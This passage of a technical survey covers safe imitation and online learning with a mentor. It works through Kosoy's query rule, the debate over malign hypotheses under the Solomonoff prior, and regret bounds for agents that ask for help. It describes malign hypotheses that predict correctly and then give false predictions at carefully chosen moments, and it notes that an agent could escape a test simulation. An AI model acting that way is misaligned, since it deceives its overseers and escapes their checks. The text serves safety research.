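Take 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, 16 of them malign. Then δ = 1/1,024 and ε = 1/64. The rough formula gives 6 + 16 = 22 queries, and the bound above gives 37. The exact worst case lies in between. In terms of numbers of hypotheses, the learner queries when the two sides differ by 16 or less. The adversary keeps as many survivors as it can each time, and the pool shrinks like this:

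1,024 → 520 → 268 → 142 → 79 → 47 → 31 → 23 → 19 → 17 → 16

That takes ten queries. With 16 survivors, any disagreement leads to a query, and each query may remove only one hypothesis. The last fifteen false hypotheses therefore take fifteen more queries, for a total of 25.

The same calculation gives the worst case for other pools of equally weighted hypotheses:

| Malign hypotheses | Most queries, N = 1,024 | Most queries, N = 1,048,576 |
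|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 25 | 35 |
| 64 | 73 | 83 |
| 256 | 265 | 275 |
| 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,042 |

Making the pool a thousand times larger with ordinary hypotheses adds only about ten queries, whereas each additional malign hypothesis adds about one. But if the malign share stays at one in 64, the larger pool contains 16,384 malign hypotheses and the limit is 16,403 queries. The learner therefore needs a small ratio ε/δ, not just a small ε, where ε/δ is the total weight of the malign hypotheses divided by the weight of the true one.

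### What Kosoy's rule assumes about safety

Kosoy's rule protects the learner only under four assumptions:

- The designers know a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.
- They know an upper limit ε on the combined prior weight of the malign hypotheses.
- A learner that uses only hypotheses that are not malign is safe. In other words, errors by ordinary wrong hypotheses are harmless.
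- Querying never makes a safe course of action unsafe.

The third assumption matters a great deal because the rule does not prevent mistakes. Suppose the pool contains one true hypothesis, 16 malign ones and 1,007 ordinary wrong ones, and all the ordinary ones give the same wrong answer to some question. They outvote the rest by at least 990, so the learner follows them without querying. If it sees right answers only when it queries, it makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. The rule does not limit the number of such mistakes and relies on their doing no serious harm.

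Kosoy wanted a formal justification for this assumption, and had called an earlier version cheating. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. One could instead assume that every dangerous strategy is complicated relative to the demonstrator's behaviour, so a vote among ordinary hypotheses is unlikely to produce one by accident.

The fourth assumption fails if delay is dangerous. Christiano asked whether many well-designed systems might all stop to ask at the same moment, when doing nothing is harmful. The system may also be vulnerable to attacks that do not involve its choice of action. Kosoy noted that an AI taking an action and a human taking the same action are physically different events, and that a computation can have physical side effects that the theory ignores.

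The restriction to deterministic hypotheses also matters. Christiano accepted that Kosoy's rule settled the number of queries for a deterministic demonstrator. If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of recommending an obviously different action. Christiano expected the number of queries in that case to be of order (ε/δ)². Ignoring constant factors, a ratio of 16 would then require about 256 queries. Cohen was less sure that the deterministic argument would carry over. Error probabilities that approach zero can still add up to infinity, which cannot happen when every probability is 0 or 1.

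### Pools that training doesn't provide

Both Cohen's agent and Kosoy's rule need a pool that contains the true hypothesis, but training a neural network usually produces a single model. Christiano compared training to a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and estimated that running enough hypotheses side by side to apply Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

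Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, doubted this would be enough, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If they all make the same error, they agree, and the agent doesn't ask. Another commenter on Cohen's post thought such a group would still be safer than one network but might not contain anything close to the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis.

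### How large is ε/δ?

The dispute over ε/δ is mostly about the lengths of computer programs. Under the Solomonoff prior, the standard theoretical choice, each hypothesis is a program and every extra bit halves its weight. If the malign programs together outweigh the true one by 10 bits, the ratio is about a thousand and the queries are feasible. At 100 bits, a mentor answering a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years.

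Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, based on an earlier argument (Christiano, 2016). A program that predicts human behaviour has to describe our world and then specify where in it the data come from. A shorter program might describe a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings want to influence other worlds, they might simulate ours and predict our data correctly until a false prediction is useful to them. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains that running that universe and finding the human inside its simulation could be simpler than describing the human directly.

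Cohen estimated that malign programs are longer than the true one. A malign program has to work out the right answer and also decide when to give a false one, so removing the second part should leave a shorter program. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately. For example, a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. If the true hypothesis is the long program, the short program that generates it is simpler.

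Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later developed the case for a small ratio. In Christiano's scenario, the beings do not know which world they need to imitate, so they pick one at random from the worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter argue that a program could pick from the same set of worlds directly, without simulating any beings. This program would be shorter because it would not have to explain why the beings exist or why they would bother with a resource-intensive scheme whose results they cannot check. Finding the right place in the chosen world takes the same number of bits either way. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own world too.

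Kosoy's initial view was closer to Cohen's. Kosoy argued that if our world's laws were much easier to describe as part of such a simulation, we would probably be living in one, and risks from AI would be the least of our worries. If they were not much easier to describe that way, ε/δ should not be large. Kosoy later withdrew this argument and accepted that a malign hypothesis could save many bits when specifying where the data come from, because the beings would choose to simulate exactly the places where someone is using a predictor to make important decisions.

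Kosoy then proposed changing the prior to remove this saving. One part of the new prior describes the world and favours short programs. The other part describes how to get from the world to the data, and favours programs that are easy to run, even if they are long. The true hypothesis would no longer lose weight for a long description of where the data come from, so malign hypotheses would gain little by shortening that description. Christiano found this approach frightening, since any remaining flaw in the prior could give an attacker an advantage. Kosoy thought that most flaws would change ε and δ by similar factors and leave their ratio about the same.

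A later post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry doesn't depend much on the Solomonoff prior. If so, changing the prior may not be enough.

Proving that a malign program must be longer than an honest one with the same predictions would settle much of the dispute. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objects that nobody knows how to prove this, and that it is a mistake to assume it merely because the malign program seems to need extra parts. This objection also applies to Cohen and Hutter, who compare verbal descriptions of programs and do not calculate the programs' lengths.

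In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to partly agree with Christiano. Wyeth had thought that the Solomonoff prior would give the simulation hypothesis about as much weight as we should. But the prior does not include the fact that any real predictor runs on a computer somewhere in the world. It therefore needs bits to specify that place, while a universe whose inhabitants look for predictors does not need most of those bits.

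Wyeth still guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have enough computing power to run the simulations, and contain beings who want to influence worlds they can never visit. Even then, Wyeth did not expect the malign hypothesis to start with much more weight than its rivals, and it would lose weight each time an important moment passed without interference. No one in this debate has calculated ε/δ for an actual pool of hypotheses.

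In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant argued that a predictor based on short programs is trustworthy because a theorem limits its total error over all rounds. Another replied that the theorem does not exclude malign hypotheses, because their total error is also very small and their few false predictions can come at carefully chosen times.

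## Guarantees for an agent that can ask a mentor

An agent that asks a mentor whenever its hypotheses disagree can need about as many queries as there are hypotheses. It can need fewer if it is allowed to take a small risk and can tell which situations are alike. Its goal is then to keep the chance of catastrophe over the whole run close to the mentor's, rather than to make few mistakes.

### Making the fatal mistakes in training

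In some early models, the agent can make its catastrophic mistakes during testing, where they do no harm. A judge can look at any record of observations and actions and decide whether the agent made a catastrophic choice. There is no time to ask the judge once the agent is deployed, but before then the designers can test the agent in as many invented situations as they like.

With unlimited testing, developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent does something catastrophic, add a record of the failure to the agent's training data with a penalty, and repeat until they find no more. This process ends if the agent learns well. But no computer can search every environment, so a second AI would have to look for failures, and the agent would be safe only if this AI found every failure that might later occur in the world. The judge may also fail to recognize a harmful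 action by a very capable agent.

In a related model, the learner is judged by how many tests it needs to choose one of several policies. A policy's score is its reward minus 1/τ times its risk of catastrophe, where τ is the risk that the designers will tolerate. If τ is one in a million, each catastrophe lowers the score by a million. A standard method that tests policies in ordinary situations then needs a number of tests proportional to about 1/τ², or 10^12, because dangerous situations rarely come up. A learner with a rough idea of which situations are dangerous can test policies in those instead. If rewards are at most 1, the learner may miss the best score by 0.1, and its guess gives every dangerous situation at least a tenth of its true share of the catastrophes, then the factor of 10^12 falls to 144, however small τ is.

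A later version has no separate training phase. In each round, the learner either runs a test, which reveals the risk but has no real consequences, or takes a real action. It tests more often when its estimate of the risk is higher, and always tests when the estimate is above a certain limit. Its regret and its number of tests both grow as T^(5/6) over T rounds, which is about 100,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

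This version requires risk estimates that are never too low and a choice that is always safe. A self-driving car on a motorway may have no such choice. Both versions also assume that tests are harmless, which is false if the agent can escape from the simulation.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the judge with a mentor who shows the agent what to do. In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t describing its situation, then either takes an action y_t or queries the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

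The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T rounds is therefore the probability of getting through the whole run safely. If m(x_t) is the mentor's action, the agent's regret is

R(T) = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

The agent never sees a payoff, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback comes from asking the mentor.

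Plaut and colleagues require both the share of rounds with a query and the total regret to approach zero as T grows. The standard goal in online learning is weaker, because only the average regret per round has to approach zero.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent makes √T mistakes in T rounds. The table compares mistakes that each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe with mistakes that each carry a risk of 1/T.

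| Rounds (T) | Mistakes | Average added risk per round, at 10% per mistake | Chance of survival, at 10% per mistake | Chance of survival, at 1/T per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 10^(−46) | 99.9% |

If each mistake carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and mistakes keep accumulating, catastrophe becomes almost certain even if the average number of mistakes per round approaches zero. A halving learner that makes ten mistakes would have only a 35% chance of survival, however long it runs. For the total risk to vanish, the risk per mistake has to fall faster than the number of mistakes grows.

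Total regret is smaller when the planned run is longer, because an agent that knows it will face a million rounds follows stricter rules from the start than one that knows it will face a thousand. Within a single run, total regret cannot shrink, since the risks already taken still count toward it.

### Learning from similar situations

In Christiano's example of N potentially fatal decisions, a safe learner needs so many queries because an answer about one decision gives it no information about the others. Plaut and colleagues add such information by assuming what they call local generalization. If x and x' are two inputs, then

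|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x'))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x')

where L is a fixed number. In words, doing in situation x what the mentor would do in a similar situation x' is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x. If the mentor would act differently in two situations, and confusing them would be certain death, the two must be at least 1/L apart.

The distance need not be physical. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place these two spots far apart. The agent needs to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know L or the full description.

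Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any agent whose share of queries approaches zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

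The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the risk never jumps. Because the coin tosses are separate, an answer in one section doesn't help in the next.

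Suppose L = 1 and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. The proof sets f to about the square root of the product of queries and rounds, which is 31,623 here. The agent never makes a query in at least 96% of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong in nearly half of all rounds. Each wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent takes almost half a million of them, so its chance of survival is only about 2%. With 10,000 queries in 100 million rounds, that chance falls to about four in a million.

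The number of sections has to be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. With a million sections, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least 61%.

### What the agent must know about the mentor

The mentor in this proof can follow any pattern of actions across the sections, and the number of sections grows with T. Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the mentor to a known set of policies, each of which assigns an action to every input. With two possible actions, a policy is what earlier sections of this report called a hypothesis, and the mentor's policy is the perfect expert.

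They prove that total regret and the share of queries can both approach zero in two cases:

- The set of policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the condition for a finite mistake bound. The inputs can then arise in any way.
- The set has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, and the inputs are smoothed. This means that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for each input, and can make no group of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw.

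If σ = 0.1, for example, any 1% of the possible situations can come up at most 10% of the time. This restriction stops the adversary from always asking about the exact midpoint, as it could when the device's temperature limit could be any real number. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is enough without smoothing.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent uses Hedge, which picks experts at random according to their weights, and also checks whether the situation is familiar. Its settings are the number of rounds T, the probability p of a random query, and a distance r.

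1. If the set of policies is infinite, the agent replaces it with a finite list that contains a close match for every policy in the set.
2. In each round, it queries the mentor with probability p and lowers the weight of every policy that gave a different action.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
4. The agent looks through its record of earlier situations for one within distance r in which the mentor took this same action. If it finds one, it takes the action.
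5. If it finds none, it queries the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the situation and the answer to its record.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, including those in familiar situations. The check limits the harm from each one. When the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor took that action in a situation at most r away, so the mistake adds a risk of at most Lr. The chance that at least one mistake leads to catastrophe is no greater than the sum of these added risks. This gives

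regret ≤ Lr × (number of mistakes)

Suppose the mentor follows one of 2^20 policies (about a million), there are two actions, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and L = 1. For a million rounds, the agent sets p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. This version of Hedge makes at most 2 ln N / p² mistakes in expectation, where N is the number of policies, which comes to about 2,773 here. Together, these mistakes add at most 28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

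The agent makes about 100,000 random queries. It also queries when a situation is unfamiliar. Its proposed action is wrong in at most 2,772 of these queries on average. When the proposed action is right, the situation must be more than 0.0001 from every recorded one with the same answer. At most 10,000 such situations fit between 0 and 1 for each of the two actions, which adds at most 20,000 queries. In total, the agent queries in at most about 12% of the rounds. The enumeration algorithm would make no mistakes with this pool, but an adversary could make it query in every round.

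### How fast the risk and the queries fall

To make both total regret and the share of queries approach zero, the agent reduces r and p as the planned run gets longer. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret is of order

T^(−1/(2n + 1))

and the number of queries is of order

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

ignoring logarithms and constant factors, which include L and the dimension of the set of policies. In the table, all of these are set to 1, so the figures show only how the bounds scale.

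| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret after a million rounds | Rounds with a query | Rounds needed for a regret of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10^6 |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10^10 |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10^42 |

The bounds worsen quickly as situations take more numbers to describe, because the agent needs a recorded answer near every situation it meets. Ten thousand points can cover a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.0001, but covering a square with sides of that length at the same intervals takes a hundred million. Describing a hospital patient or a busy street takes far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would be useless there in practice unless someone found a much shorter description that still met the assumption.

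With more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each action to learn whether the mentor would take it. The agent asks the mentor if any copy calls for a query, or if no copy predicts that the mentor would take its action. The bounds on regret and queries grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### The agent inherits the mentor's risk

The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, who may be fallible. If the mentor would survive the run with probability 99.9% and the agent's regret is 1%, the agent survives with probability at least 98.9%.

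The guarantee is worthless if the mentor is bad. If a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its chance of surviving a million rounds is about 0.005%. No agent's regret can exceed that, so even a reckless agent satisfies the bound. Plaut and colleagues reply that people should not use AI for a high-stakes task if no mentor can do it safely.

The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who answers the same question differently when tired. Cohen's imitation learner can handle a mentor who acts at random, but it requires a prior weight for the true model of that mentor. This agent instead requires a set of policies and a measure of distance.

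Other researchers try to do better than a fallible adviser. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for a learner that pays for experts' answers and learns to correct them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that never sees its rewards. When the demonstrator may act badly, the bound on total regret grows as √T, which is good enough for ordinary questions but would not keep the total risk of catastrophe small.

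### When actions change what comes next

An agent that avoids disaster may still achieve nothing. The 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics therefore adds rewards between 0 and 1 and lets each action affect the next situation. The agent cannot restart, and some situations are impossible to escape.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

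The example also shows why the definition of regret matters. Some earlier work compares the agent's actions with the best ones available in the situations the agent actually reached. Under that definition, an agent in Hell has almost no regret, because nothing it could do there would help. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the agent start from the same place and act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

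Their proof has three steps. The first takes any learner designed for full feedback and shows it the right answer only in randomly chosen rounds. A learner that makes at most M mistakes under full feedback makes at most M/p mistakes on average when it sees the answer with probability p. The second step adds the check for familiar situations, as before.

The halving algorithm can therefore replace Hedge. With 2^20 policies, it makes at most 20 mistakes under full feedback, and so at most 200 on average if p = 0.1. With the same settings as before, these mistakes add at most 2% to the risk of catastrophe, instead of 28%, and the agent still queries in about 12% of the rounds. With 2^30 policies, they add at most 3%. The bound on the added risk grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and it requires local generalization.

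The agent can reduce the risk further by requiring closer matches. If r is 0.00001, the limit for 2^20 policies falls from 2% to 0.2%, but the agent may have to query in up to 30% of the rounds.

The third step needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts, one from being in worse situations than the mentor and one from taking worse actions in those situations. If every wrong action changes the probabilities of what happens next only slightly, the distribution of situations the agent faces stays close to the mentor's. If the total added risk is also at most R, the agent loses at most (T + 1)R in reward. In the example with 2^20 policies, it loses at most about 20,000 of a possible million.

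In general, the lost reward is of order

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

and so is the number of queries. The average loss per round approaches zero, but the total does not. This is unavoidable when one error can ruin everything afterward, because even a 1% chance of an early disaster can cost 1% of all future reward.

Earlier results by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019) also covered irreversible errors, but they assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor in the long run if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one, while the agent in the 2025 paper aims only to match its mentor.

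Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Listing a close match for every policy can take too much computation. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, but recognizing unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. They suggest giving the agent a collection of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so it doesn't need to cover every region with new queries.

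### Without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only abstain or commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. As in apple tasting, the agent can only find out whether committing is safe by committing.

Learning is again possible because similar situations have similar rewards. Each situation is a point in space, and the origin represents the conditions in which the agent learned its policy. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. The farther a situation is from the origin, the more the agent could lose by committing.

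Liaw and Plaut prove that recklessness and caution can both fail. If the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is at distance T, the agent cannot know whether committing earns 1 or loses LT − 1. An agent that commits once could lose about as much as it could earn in the whole run, but one that never commits might give up a reward of 1 in every round.

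Their algorithm explores only near the origin:

1. The agent always abstains at distances well beyond ln T.
2. It divides the region closer in into small cells.
3. It commits in each cell until its results show with high confidence that committing there is harmful. From then on, it abstains in that cell.

For a million rounds, ln T is about 13.8. If L = 1, a mistake inside the region lowers the total reward by at most about 14, which is small in a run that could earn a million. When the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero. But the bound is weak. If one number describes each situation, the bound's main term, ignoring constant factors, is T^(2/3) × (ln T)². For a million rounds, that is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most one million.

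Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable for every number of rounds T. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million rounds, but an agent with a trillion rounds ahead could recover from it. The agent therefore experiments in a larger region when the run is longer, and may try situations that it would refuse to try in a short run. A death caused by the agent is irreparable however long the run is, so they suggest modelling catastrophes as situations with no way out.
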